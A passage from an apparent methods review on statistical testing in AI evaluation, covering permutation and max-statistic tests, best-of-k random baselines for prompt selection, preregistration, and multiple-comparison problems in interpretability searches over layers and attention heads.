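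A correction estimated from data also adds uncertainty. Two sets of questions usually differ in wording, so Braun subtracts a baseline that measures how well a probe separates two halves of the reference set. On real models deliberately exposed to some test questions, this baseline varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much between random splits as the null distribution did. Including this variation in the null raised Braun's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

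The baseline must also match the main comparison in sample size, because a probe's accuracy depends on how many examples it learns from. Splitting a reference set in half leaves each half with fewer questions than the main comparison. In one of Braun's two simulators, this smaller baseline gave a false-positive rate of 0.217, while a baseline of the right size gave 0.067. In the other simulator the two baselines agreed, so the mismatch does not always matter. Braun still recommends collecting twice as many reference questions as suspect ones, which is easy to do when planning a study. The number of features can also inflate the false-positive rate. When Braun compared the probe's accuracy directly with that of a control probe trained on surface features of the text, increasing the control's features from 96 to 1,200 raised the false-positive rate from 0.030 to 0.988.

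Finally, the null must score the same items, or items that differ only by chance. Alve left out hospitalised patients in one analysis, in case ward routine explained their activity, and computed a new null for the remaining 50 participants, because a null from the full group does not apply to part of it. In contamination tests, researchers have often compared older questions with questions written after the model's training. Braun cites earlier work in which a classifier separated such sets well from the text alone. Shuffling labels between such sets is invalid because the labels are not exchangeable, even if the model has memorised nothing. *DOMIC* notes that no procedure can confirm exchangeability from a single data set. The assurance has to come from the design, for example from assigning items or training runs to groups at random.

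When a full match is impossible, researchers can state what differs. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies the same fitting, normalisation and intervention to its shuffled data and its real data. It reports that shuffling changes which answer options appear together, so it does not claim that the null has the same effective number of free parameters.

### No change at all, or no change on average

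*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a permutation test as a test of exchangeability itself. For two groups of trained models, exchangeability is a strong null hypothesis because it means the training leaves the whole distribution of scores unchanged, including its spread. A weaker null hypothesis is that the training leaves the average score unchanged. A team that claims its training makes models admit uncertainty more often usually means that the average went up. A best-of-k comparison tests the stronger hypothesis and can reject it when only the spread has changed.

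Suppose the control checkpoints all have a true rate of 10%, and noise gives their scores a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. Fine-tuning leaves the average at 10% but raises the rate in some checkpoints and lowers it in others, which increases the standard deviation of the scores to 3.0 points. If the errors are independent, the best of 20 control checkpoints exceeds 15.9% in 5% of studies, while the best of 20 fine-tuned checkpoints exceeds it in 38%. This gap grows with the number of checkpoints, because the maximum depends on the upper tail, where a difference in spread has its largest effect. If the cutoff is reset so that the best control checkpoint still exceeds it in 5% of studies, the best fine-tuned checkpoint exceeds it in 12% with one checkpoint per group and 64% with 100. Even if fine-tuning had lowered the average to 9%, the best of 20 would exceed 15.9% in 19% of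 studies, and the team might report an increase.

Rejecting the stronger hypothesis is correct, because training did change the scores. If the checkpoints' true rates differ, the best one may even be useful. But the extra spread can also come from measurement alone, and then the top-scoring checkpoint is no better than the rest. This could happen if the team sampled one reply per prompt from the fine-tuned checkpoints but averaged several per prompt from the control checkpoints.

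Permutation tests have a similar weakness even when nobody selects anything. Take m treated runs whose scores have variance P and n control runs whose scores have variance Q, with equal averages. The difference between the two sample means has variance P/m + Q/n. Shuffling draws both groups from a pool with variance (mP + nQ)/(m + n). Multiplying this by 1/m + 1/n gives the variance of the shuffled difference, P/n + Q/m, with the group sizes swapped. The two variances are equal only if the groups have the same size or the same variance. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) works through the same mismatch. With 10 treated runs, 40 control runs and a treated variance four times as large, the normal approximation gives a false-positive rate of 13% instead of 5%.

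A permutation test can reject a true null hypothesis too often even with large samples. In *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, Chung and Romano (2013) simulated comparing the medians of two normal distributions with the same median but different spreads. With 401 observations in each group, the test rejected in 22% of cases at a 5% threshold. Dividing the difference by its estimated standard error, and recalculating that standard error after every shuffle, reduced the rate to 5%. This correction, called studentising, keeps the test exact when the distributions are identical and makes it approximately valid in large samples when only the averages or medians are equal.

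Chung and Romano's result covers statistics such as means and medians, whose errors behave like an average over many observations. The maximum of a fixed number of candidates does not behave that way, so studentising cannot turn a best-of-k comparison into a test of averages. To make a claim about the average effect, a team should compare averages over separately trained runs and report the best checkpoint separately.

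### Choices that the null cannot repeat

Rerunning A repeats only the search that the researcher recorded and put into A. Alve stresses that the test cannot correct for choices the researcher made in response to earlier results while developing A. If the researcher tried three definitions of admitting uncertainty and kept the most promising, a null that uses only the final definition leaves out two of the three attempts.

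A null distribution may need to account for the analyses a team would have run on different data, as well as those it ran. According to the "garden of forking paths" argument, which *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises, a p-value can be invalid even if the researcher ran a single test. Suppose a team reads some replies, notices many hedges and decides to count hedges as admissions. It has run one analysis, but it would have run another if the replies had looked different. A faithful null would have to include the rule by which the team chooses an analysis after reading the replies, and few people could write that rule down. Even careful records may not capture enough. In a study cited by *ForkSCOPE*, many teams analysed the same question, and the decisions that the organisers identified explained 2.6% of the variance in the results, while 95.2% remained unexplained.

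Criteria for success can change in the same way. *AusClinBench* raised its pass mark from 90% to 95% after seeing results, and disclosed that this made it easier to conclude that models fail. Simulating the new rule cannot reproduce the reasons for changing it.

The remedies are to fix the analysis in advance, which researchers do publicly through preregistration, or to test the finished procedure on new data. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fixing the analysis in advance helps when language models do the analysing. The researchers gave eleven models ten rounds each to analyse experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had no effect. When the models could revise their analysis after seeing each estimate and then choose which one to report, they reported an effect in 11.1% of experiments. Their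 first analyses, chosen before they saw any results, gave 7.5%. When the researchers released the data in batches and made each model fix its analysis of a batch before seeing the outcomes, the rate was 6.8%. The first analyses already exceeded the intended 5%, so the search added only about 3.6 points.

Preregistration protects a study best when the data do not exist yet, but anyone can query an existing language model before registering a plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, therefore propose that researchers commit to a procedure and then run it on the first suitable model that a company releases afterwards. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with no true effect. Combinations that produced a false effect in one model did not produce one in the next model in 73.9% of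 cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. In their own preregistered test, six of seven false effects disappeared.

Some of those effects were probably luck from the start. On the second task, the researchers counted a rate of 53% as a false effect when the correct rate was 50%. With 100 comparisons, chance alone produces a rate of 53% or higher about 31% of the time. A new model removes that kind of luck but not a bias that the old and new models share. Such a bias may explain why about a quarter of the false effects persisted.

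### The cost in statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. Searching among candidates reduces power because the cutoff must rise to account for the search. Suppose 19 checkpoints have a true rate of 10% and one has a true rate of 16%. A team that named the better checkpoint in advance would detect the improvement about 83% of the time, compared with about 53% if it picked the checkpoint with the highest observed rate and used the correct cutoff for independent errors.

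Alve compared the power of the permutation test with that of the participant bootstrap, which resamples finished scores. For the larger of two simulated effects, the permutation test detected the effect in 25.0% of studies with 20 participants, and the bootstrap in 37.5%. Both detected it in 51.7% of studies with 40 participants, and with 80 the rates were 92.5% and 95.0%. The permutation test therefore loses power mostly in small studies. Even there, the bootstrap's advantage is overstated, because it also reported an effect in 15% of the 20-participant studies that had none. All these simulations used a single type of classifier with no choice between candidates, so they measure the power lost by refitting under shuffled labels but not the further loss from a search.

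A test can also avoid false positives by detecting very little. After Liang and colleagues switched to choosing checkpoints by log loss, they added a weak real signal of about 0.005 nats (the unit of log loss) to the routing. The repaired comparison of the two probes missed it in all 20 trials in each of two settings. The permutation test, which has a better guarantee against false positives and used the same checkpoint rule, detected the signal in 11 of 20 trials in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. It raised one false alarm in 40 trials without a signal.

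The number of shuffles also limits the p-value, which cannot fall below 1/(B + 1) with B shuffles. Reaching a 5% threshold therefore takes at least 19 shuffles. In Alve's study of smartphone data, 9 of 57 shuffled results equalled or exceeded the real one, giving p = 0.17. The p-value could have been as low as 0.017, so the number of shuffles does not explain the negative result. But only 7 of the 38 participants had the positive label, and a study with so few could easily miss a moderate effect.

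Braun recommends reporting a detection floor, the smallest effect a test would find 80% of the time, with every negative result. The floor depends on details that don't show up in the false-positive rate. In one set of simulations, Braun made the baseline worse by splitting the reference questions according to a less relevant feature of their text. The false-positive rate stayed at or below 5%, but power fell from 82.5% to 45%.

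## Random guessers given the same number of tries

Repeating a whole analysis on shuffled labels takes many runs, but multiple-choice tests allow a shortcut. A model that knows none of the answers should do no better than a random guesser, and random guessers' scores follow a known distribution. Yauney and Mimno used this shortcut to build the maximum random baseline. With this baseline, a researcher who tries t prompts and reports the most accurate one compares it with the most accurate of t random guessers.

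### From one guesser to the best of t

Take a test of n questions with m options each. A guesser who picks uniformly gets each question right with probability p = 1/m, whatever the mix of correct answers. The number of correct answers X then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. Let F(k) be the probability of at most k correct answers. As in the bell-curve calculation, the best of t independent guessers gets at most k right with probability F(k)^t. The best guesser therefore gets exactly k right with probability F(k)^t − F(k−1)^t, and the expected best accuracy is

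(1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)^t − F(k−1)^t], summed over k from 0 to n.

The probability that the best guesser gets at least k right, which serves as the p-value, is

1 − F(k−1)^t.

With t = 1, both formulas reduce to the ordinary comparison with chance.

On 100 two-choice questions, one guesser averages 50%. The best of ten averages 57.7% by the formula (Yauney and Mimno print 57.5%). The p-values for some possible scores are:

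| Correct out of 100 | p-value against one guesser | p-value against the best of ten | Most prompts for which p stays below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.067 | 0.50 | none |
| 60 | 0.028 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 15 |
| 70 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 | about 1,300 |

The expected maximum is an average, so beating it is weak evidence. If all ten prompts only produced guesses, the best prompt would still score above 57.7% in half of all studies. It would score above 50% in 99.8% of them, so the ordinary 50% baseline is almost useless here. To keep the false-positive rate below 5%, a researcher needs to use the p-value, which here requires at least 64 correct answers.

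Larger tests shrink the problem quickly. With 1,000 questions, the best of ten guessers averages only 52.4%, and it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach 57.5%. But small validation sets are still in use. The prompt optimiser in *ESPO* (2026) chooses among about ten candidates on 30 examples, where the best of ten two-choice guessers would average 64%. *ESPO* treats this as a multiple-testing problem. It resamples the 30 examples 20 times and keeps the candidate that wins most often. Resampling favours candidates whose lead does not depend on one or two examples, but it cannot show whether the 30 examples as a whole happened to suit one candidate.

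The comparison is unfair in the other direction if only the baseline gets many tries. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) considers 1,000 classifiers with a true accuracy of 90%, tested on 3,000 cases. The highest score among them averages 91.7%. A new classifier with a true accuracy of about 91.1% is better than all of them, but its single score would reach 91.7% only one time in ten.

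### Experiments on models from 2023 and 2024

Yauney and Mimno applied their baseline to six open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama-2, OLMo, Falcon and an instruction-following counterpart of each. They reduced the models' weights to 4-bit precision, partly to make the setting harder. They tested the models on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, using at most 200 questions from each. Every prompt contained one, two or four solved examples, and they usually tried 200 different choices of examples. Testing every combination of model, task and number of examples gave 288 results.

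The best prompt beat the ordinary baseline in 255 cases, and in 199 of these it also beat the maximum random baseline, which is the expected best score among as many random guessers as there were prompts. In the other 56, or 22%, it did not. Five tasks produced 51 of those 56 cases and eight tasks produced none, so the 22% mostly reflects a few tasks that the models could barely do. In one of the five, the model had to name a film from a row of emojis. With 100 questions and five options, one random guesser averages 20%, but the best of 200 averages over 31%. When the researchers repeated the experiments with the weights at full precision, the share fell to 15.8%.

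They also re-analysed published results from two other teams. Mizrahi and colleagues tried ten wordings of each instruction. On BIG-bench Hard, 152 of their 165 results beat the ordinary baseline and 147 beat the stronger one, which is 3.3% fewer. On BIG-bench Lite, 116 of 117 beat the ordinary baseline and 109 beat the stronger one, which is 6.0% fewer. Sclar and colleagues searched 320 prompt formats on 53 tasks with 1,000 questions each, and the count fell by 9.8%, from 51 to 46. The losses are smaller because these studies tried fewer prompts or asked more questions, and because many of the models scored well above chance. Today's models are far stronger, so the baseline now matters mainly for tests on which they still score close to chance.

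### Predicting success on held-out questions

If the stronger baseline filters out luck, prompts that beat it should do better on new questions. Yauney and Mimno randomly split each task 100 times into a validation set (75%) and a test set (25%). For each split, they chose the best of 200 prompts on the validation set and checked whether it scored above chance on the test set. It did 73% of the time.

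The ordinary baseline predicted that outcome correctly in 82% of cases and the maximum random baseline in 79%, but the maximum random baseline had the higher AUROC, 0.80 against 0.67. The published precision and recall explain the difference. Out of 100 winning prompts, about 73 succeed on the test set and 27 fail. The ordinary baseline approves 72 of the successes but also about 17 of the failures. The maximum random baseline approves about 58 successes and only 5 failures. The lenient baseline has higher accuracy because successes are common, and a rule that approved every prompt would be right 73% of the time. For a yes-or-no prediction, AUROC is the average of the share of successes approved and the share of failures rejected, so it gives both groups equal weight.

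For a fixed t, the stronger baseline adds no information about which prompts are better, because raising F to the power t leaves the order of the results unchanged. Yauney and Mimno therefore describe the two baselines as two points on the same curve. When they ranked results by how improbable each was under guessing, both baselines gave an AUROC of 0.90. The order would change only if some teams had tried many more prompts than others.

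When each task was scored separately, the stronger baseline had the higher AUROC on five tasks and the ordinary one on six, so much of the stronger baseline's pooled advantage probably comes from distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. The outcome was also noisy because the test sets had at most 50 questions. A pure guesser scores above 50% on 50 two-choice questions about 44% of the time.

Yauney and Mimno advise researchers not to use the test set until their best prompt beats the stronger baseline on the validation set. This saves test data for prompts that are likely to succeed, but it also sets aside about a fifth of the prompts that would have succeeded. When a team tests its best prompt on fresh questions, the ordinary baseline applies to that score because the team measured it only once.

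### Guessers that do not guess evenly

The formula assumes that a model without knowledge picks each option equally often and independently on each question, but many models do not. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the small model Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" in 81% of its replies to four-option questions. When the correct answer was any other letter, its accuracy was below the 25% expected from random guessing. The solved examples in a prompt can also make a model favor certain letters. Llama-3-8B copied the examples' answer letters, so it tended to get questions with the same correct letter right or wrong together. This matters for the experiments above because their prompts used different solved examples.

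Suppose a prompt makes a model answer "A" on 90% of two-choice questions, regardless of their content. If "A" is correct on 60 of 100 questions, the model averages 58% from this bias alone. That exceeds the maximum random baseline for ten prompts, so the baseline is too low. If "A" is correct on exactly 50, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy is 3 points, compared with 5 for random guessing. The best of ten such prompts then gains about 4.6 points instead of 7.7, so the baseline is too high.

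Ali suggests moving the options through every position and counting a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all of them. With four options, a guesser with any fixed preference among the letters then succeeds on at most one question in 256. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) adds a guesser that gives the same answer to every question. Shuffling the options stops it from benefiting from a common letter, but it can still benefit from a common label, such as "no" on a test where most answers are "no".

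On some tests, the chance level depends on the guessing strategy. In the malware section of *CyberSOCEval* (2025), questions have nine options and any number of them may be correct. A guesser who first picks at random how many options to select would get 0.63% of the questions fully right, while one who always selects a single option would get 4.3%. The researcher has to choose a strategy before calculating the best of t, and the most successful simple strategy is the safer choice.

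The formula also assumes that the t guessers are independent, while prompts for the same model share many errors. Assuming independence makes the expected maximum too high, but it affects a strict cutoff less. When Møllersen and Holsbø gave the errors of their 1,000 classifiers a correlation of 0.36, the average best score dropped from 91.73% to 91.40%. The upper end of its 95% range fell only from 92.13% to 92.07%, because shared errors make the best score vary more between test sets. At much higher correlations the cutoff falls further, as it did for the 20 unchanged checkpoints. Prompts that fail to beat the stronger baseline may therefore still have a small real advantage over guessing.

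### When the untrained model does not guess

Random guessing is usually the wrong null for a trained behaviour. The team that fine-tuned a model to admit uncertainty started from a rate of 10%. If it compared its best checkpoint with the best of 20 coin-flippers on 200 prompts, the score to beat would be about 57%, and a rise from 10% to 40% would count as a failure. If the model had instead started at 70%, every checkpoint would pass even if training had changed nothing. The team can replace p in the formula with the original model's rate, but it has only an estimate of that rate. If the true rate were 12% instead of 10%, the best of 20 unchanged checkpoints would average about 16% instead of 14%.

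Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, replaced the guesser with the original prompt. They studied prompts meant to improve a model's accuracy on whichever group of examples it handled worst, such as comments about one ethnic group in a test of toxicity detection. They drew 4,000 resamples of the test examples and scored every prompt on each. They then subtracted each prompt's gain over the original prompt on the real test set from its gain on each resample, so that no prompt was better than the original on average. The largest remaining gain in each resample was one draw from the null distribution. Because all the prompts were scored on the same resampled examples, the null distribution kept the correlations between the prompts.

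| Test | Prompts | Best gain | Gain expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 36 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 0.74 |
| Contradictions between sentences (MultiNLI) | 33 | 3.8 points | 1.4 points | 0.014 |
| Toxic comments in six languages | 20 | 3.4 points | 1.9 points | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, the original prompt already reached 66.5% accuracy in its worst group, where guessing gives 50%. The best prompt would therefore easily have beaten 36 random guessers, even though its gain over the original was smaller than chance alone would produce. The chance gains were about three times as large as they would have been for accuracy on the whole test, because each group contains only part of the examples.

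The noise has to be estimated from the candidates themselves. Marchenko and Somov also tried simple one-line edits of the original prompt. Answers from the optimised prompts differed from the original's about twice as often as answers from these edits did, so a cutoff calculated from the edits alone was too low on all three tests.

### Several guesses at every question

Random guessing scores much higher when the metric takes the best answer to each question, as pass@k does. Ten guesses at each of 100 two-choice questions would solve 99.9% of them on average, whereas the best of ten complete sets of guesses would score 57.7%. For this reason, *ProxyThinker* (2025) excluded multiple-choice problems from its pass@k test of visual mathematics, leaving 114 problems.

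Open-ended questions can also be guessable if a few answers are common. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich et al., 2024) compared k answers sampled from a model with the k most frequent answers in the training set, using the same list for every problem. On 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH, every model in the Pythia family did worse than the list, even though each solved more problems with more attempts. With 1,000 attempts each, Llama-3-70B solved 97% of the problems and the list solved 73%. Ten samples from the model followed by 990 answers from the list solved 91%.

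Yona and colleagues also read ten of the Pythia-12B solutions that ended in the right answer and found wrong reasoning in nine. Their comparison somewhat favours the guesser, because the guesser's list never repeats an answer while a model often does. The comparison still shows that a rising pass@k score can come from guessing.

### When nobody reports the number of tries

All these calculations need t, and papers rarely give it. Yauney and Mimno checked a random sample of 20 papers on prompting with solved examples, all from one 2023 conference. Six used several prompts, three of those reported the highest score, and only one of the three stated how many times it had used the validation set.

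A reader who does not know t can still calculate how many tries would make a score unremarkable, as in the last column of the first table. On 100 two-choice questions, a score of 60 is no longer significant once the team has tried two prompts. A score of 70 could plausibly come from guessing both options with equal probability only after more than a thousand tries. If the answer key is lopsided, though, a guesser that favors the more common answer could score 70 on the first try.

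## Permuting the labels and repeating the whole search

A formula gives the distribution of random guessers' scores, but there is usually no such formula for a correlation, a probe's accuracy or the similarity of two layers. When a search uses scores like these, a researcher can go back to shuffling the labels and repeating the search.

### The highest score after each shuffle

Suppose the team wants to know which layer of its fine-tuned model best reflects uncertainty. It has 200 prompts, each with a label for whether the model admitted uncertainty, and the model has 32 layers. The team fits a probe to each layer's activity to predict the labels, and reports the layer with the most accurate probe. The max-statistic permutation test then works as follows:

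1. Score all 32 layers with the real labels and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, refit and rescore all 32 probes, and record the highest score again. It may come from a different layer.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 999.
4. Count the shuffled maxima that equal or exceed the real one, add 1 and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

The team repeats the search as part of the procedure, so Alve's proof for rerunning a whole analysis applies here too. The 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima is also a cutoff for every layer, not only the winner. If no layer carries information about the labels, the probability that any layer exceeds the cutoff is at most 5%.

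This is the "maxT" method from Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's 1993 book on resampling, where T is a standardised test statistic. Without standardising, the maximum tends to come from the noisiest candidate. If one layer's score varied twice as much as the others, it would raise the cutoff for all of them.

In 2000 the economist Halbert White published a similar test for finance, the "reality check". Someone who tries thousands of trading rules on the same price history will find some that would have made money. White's test compares the best rule's advantage over a benchmark with the best advantage in resampled histories, where the rules are adjusted so that none beats the benchmark on average. Marchenko and Somov's test for prompts works much the same way.

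The Bonferroni correction is a simpler alternative that multiplies the winner's p-value by the number of candidates. It is valid no matter how the candidates depend on one another, but it is too strict when they share most of their errors. The max-statistic test accounts for this dependence because the shuffled data retain it.

### One shuffle for all candidates

The team must use the same shuffled labels for every layer to keep the dependence between the layers' scores. Shuffling separately for each layer would make the scores independent and set the cutoff too high, as in the example of 20 checkpoints with correlated errors, so the team would miss real effects.

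Separate shuffles cause the opposite error when the claim concerns a run of neighbouring layers. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. It processes a protein in 48 successive blocks. They fitted a probe after each block to predict which parts of the protein line the pocket where a small molecule binds, and looked for the first block where this was possible. An obvious rule picks the first of three consecutive blocks that all exceed their own 5% cutoffs, but a lucky score tends to persist over several blocks because each block only adjusts the output of the one before.

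To measure how often this happens, they shuffled the pocket labels 100 times and used each shuffle at all 48 blocks, which gave 100 null curves. They then tested every curve against cutoffs from the other 99, because a curve that helps set its own cutoff would exceed it too rarely. The table compares the results with the rates that 48 independent blocks would give.

| Rule | False positives if blocks were independent | False positives measured |
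|---|---|---|
| Any one block above its cutoff | 91% | about 70% |
| Three consecutive blocks | at most 0.6% | 12–17% |
| Five consecutive blocks | below 0.01% | 4–7% |

Dependence between blocks makes it less likely that at least one exceeds its cutoff, but far more likely that several neighbours do so together. Shuffling each block separately would have made the three-block rule look extremely safe. The five-block rule comes close to the intended 5%, although 100 curves are too few to distinguish 4% from 7%.

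Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had chosen five blocks using artificial data, before they looked at the real model. The data had 65 stages and a weak signal that began at stage 20. When the noise at neighbouring stages had a correlation of 0.9, the three-stage rule placed the start of the signal at stage 1, while the five-stage rule placed it correctly. In Boltz-1 itself, the choice of rule did not matter because the probes exceeded their cutoffs at every block, so the pocket information was already present after the first one.

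Researchers can also avoid choosing a run length by using the length of the longest run above the cutoffs as the test statistic. They would compare the longest run in the real curve with the longest run in each shuffled curve.

### Why deeper networks look more alike

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if one processes images and another text. Researchers test it by giving one network images and the other the matching captions, then reporting the similarity of the best-matching pair of layers.

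Deeper networks have more layer pairs (16,384 for two networks with 128 layers each), which raises this value even when the networks are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues identified width, the number of values a layer produces for each input, as a second reason the value rises with network size. Under centered kernel alignment (CKA), the most common measure that compares the overall geometry of the two sets of outputs, even random outputs have a positive similarity, which grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of inputs. Deeper networks also tend to be wider, so the two effects add up.

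Other measures only check whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. For the k nearest neighbours among n inputs, unrelated networks share a fraction k/(n−1) on average, whatever their width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is just under 1%.

To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues apply the max-statistic test, with one shuffle of the pairing of images and captions for all layers. The 95th percentile of the maxima, with the real one included, gives a threshold τ. If T is the real maximum and M the highest value the measure can take (usually 1), the calibrated score is

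(T − τ) / (M − τ),

or zero if T is below τ. A raw similarity of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, and a perfect match remains 1. In simulations with unrelated networks, the raw maximum rose with the number of layers and the calibrated one did not. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result still produced inflation, because the search remained outside the null.

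They then repeated the original comparison on 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, with 1,024 images and captions. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability. Some of the results were:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall geometry | 0.86 | 0.45 |
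| Unbiased CKA | Overall geometry | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall geometry | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours (10 nearest) | Local neighbourhoods | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKNNA (10 nearest) | Local neighbourhoods | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The claim that overall geometry converges lost most of its support, although a correlation of 0.45 remained. The claim about neighbourhoods survived almost unchanged, including when the researchers counted the 100 nearest neighbours instead of 10. A comparison of video models with language models showed the same pattern. Better models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

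All 204 pairs were significant on both kinds of measure, mostly at p = 0.002, the lowest value that 500 shuffles allow. These p-values are evidence that the networks are related, but they could not settle on their own whether larger networks are more closely related, which was the hypothesis. The calibrated score is better suited to this question, but it subtracts a threshold based on unrelated networks. A search may gain less from luck when some candidates really do stand out, as with the one checkpoint that was truly better than 19 others. The correction could then be too large for deep networks, and some of the lost trend could be real.

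### Searches for where a model stores something

A search for a location inside a model can cover far more candidates than the model has layers. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) asked whether the distances between a language model's internal representations of demographic groups match the differences in those groups' survey answers. The study covered 169 groups of six types, such as groups defined by age and party. For each type, Robbani correlated the two sets of distances at 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B. Of these locations, 1,024 were attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another.

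Robbani shuffled the group labels repeatedly and recorded the highest correlation among the 1,024 heads each time. The 95th percentile of these maxima lay between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. The best of 1,024 heads can therefore reach a correlation of 0.4 by chance, though that value might look impressive for a single head. With the real labels, the maxima ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and were significant for all six types of group, with p-values from below 0.0005 to 0.0155.

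A maximum can be significant and still be inflated. When Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another, the correlation for age and party fell from 0.74 to about 0.6. For race and religion it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32, and the best head differed between parts of the data. The test supports the claim that some head reflects these groups, but not that a particular head does.

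A researcher may also search over measures and thresholds. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) looked for attention heads that serve the same purpose in text and in other tasks. The study scored 192 heads of the language model Gemma 4 31B on how strongly they attend to matching words in English sentences. It also used the same part of the model for four non-language tasks, such as copying strings of bits, and switched off one head at a time to see which mattered most. Four heads that ranked first or second on these tasks were also among the top 38 for matching words. The probability that four heads picked at random would all be in the top 38 is 0.0013.

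Bektursun then tested how often shuffled scores would succeed if they were searched with the same choice of thresholds and measures that the researcher had. Allowing three thresholds instead of one raised the p-value to 0.0037, and allowing three measures as well raised it to 0.0133, which is still significant but ten times the original value.

Even this null leaves out the choice of four heads. Five heads ranked first or second on the tasks, and the fifth ranked only 114th for matching words. Bektursun reports that at least four of five random heads would reach the top 38 with probability 0.006. Including the search over measures and thresholds raises that probability to about 0.05 if the three measures are independent, which makes the evidence borderline.

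In some studies, the search has several stages. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* gave Pythia-410M prompts with varying counts of two symbols. These counts changed the model's preference between two answer words, and the study searched for a small set of attention heads responsible for this effect. It ranked all 384 heads, kept 192, tested those individually, kept 48, and then built a set of up to 12 by repeatedly adding the head that helped most.

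For the null, the study randomly swapped the "high count" and "low count" labels within matched pairs of prompts and reran all these stages, including the rule for when to stop adding heads. None of the 99 trials matched the real result, so the p-value was 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 trials. The usual score divides by the size of the count effect, which is close to zero after the labels are swapped, so the null used a version without the division.

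The same logic applies to a catalogue of methods. In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) tested a tool that picks medical research topics that are likely to grow soon. A pick succeeded if the number of papers on the topic tripled within three years and reached at least 100 a year. The tool made 120 picks, 20 for each of six years, and 85 succeeded. Random picks from the same candidates would average 26.7 successes.

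Because Gracia had tried many methods, the null kept every method's rankings, shuffled the outcomes among the topics and recorded the best method's score each time. The best score never exceeded 47 in 20,000 shuffles, so trying many methods cannot by itself explain a score of 85. But Gracia knew the outcomes while developing the tool, and a null with fixed rankings cannot reproduce adjustments made in response to those outcomes. In an earlier version of the benchmark, choosing the best combination of methods after seeing the scores gave 88 successes, while the same procedure run blind gave 82. This problem will not affect the six lists of predictions that Gracia has sealed for judgement in 2029 and 2030.

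### What else a shuffle removes

Shuffling the labels breaks every connection between them and the data, including connections the researcher isn't interested in. In Robbani's study, the prompts for different groups differed only in words such as "Democrat" or "Hindu". Groups with similar names tend to have similar opinions, so a head that only reflected word similarity would also beat the shuffled data. Word similarity alone had a correlation of 0.21 to 0.64 with the survey distances.

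Robbani therefore calculated how much of the correlation remained after accounting for word similarity, using one head that had done well across several types of group. For education and income, whose labels have a natural order, the correlation dropped from 0.67 to 0.35. It stayed significant for five of the six types. The exception was race and religion, where it was 0.23 (p = 0.056).

The label swaps in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* remove even more. They test whether high and low counts are interchangeable, but prompts with different counts already produced clearly different answers. The test statistic measures how much of the count effect a set of heads removes or restores, so it can't be larger than the effect. Swapping the labels shrinks the effect towards zero, so every null trial scores low, however well the search works. The p-value of 0.01 is therefore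 weak evidence that the chosen heads are special. The study's comparison with random sets of heads from the same layers is better evidence. In the main experiment, on prompts with randomly ordered symbols, the chosen heads removed 87% of the count effect and the random sets removed 7% on average.

Bektursun shuffled the word-matching scores across all six layers, which also removes any differences between layers. Three of the four heads came from the same layer. If that layer's heads tend to match words strongly and to matter for many tasks, the two rankings would overlap even if they were unrelated within each layer. Shuffling only within layers would test for this. In a separate robot-control task, Bektursun compared the heads of a single layer and found a relation that contradicted the hypothesis.

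### When to shuffle within groups

Data often come in groups, such as the parts of one protein or several replies to one prompt. If the labels vary within a group, the researcher can shuffle them within that group. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues did this for each protein, so every protein kept its number of pocket labels. Shuffling across proteins would also have redistributed the pocket sizes, changing the null for reasons unrelated to the probe. Gröger and colleagues likewise note that grouped inputs need shuffles that preserve the groups.

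If all members of a group share a label, the researcher has to move the group as a whole. Robbani's causal study shows how much this can matter. To see which layers influence the model's answers, Robbani replaced the model's activity with activity from a prompt about another group. Each type of group had 12 pairs with 20 questions per pair, or 240 items per type. If the replacement has no systematic effect, the resulting shift is as likely to be positive as negative, so the researcher can build a null distribution by repeatedly flipping the signs at random and taking the best of the 32 layers each time.

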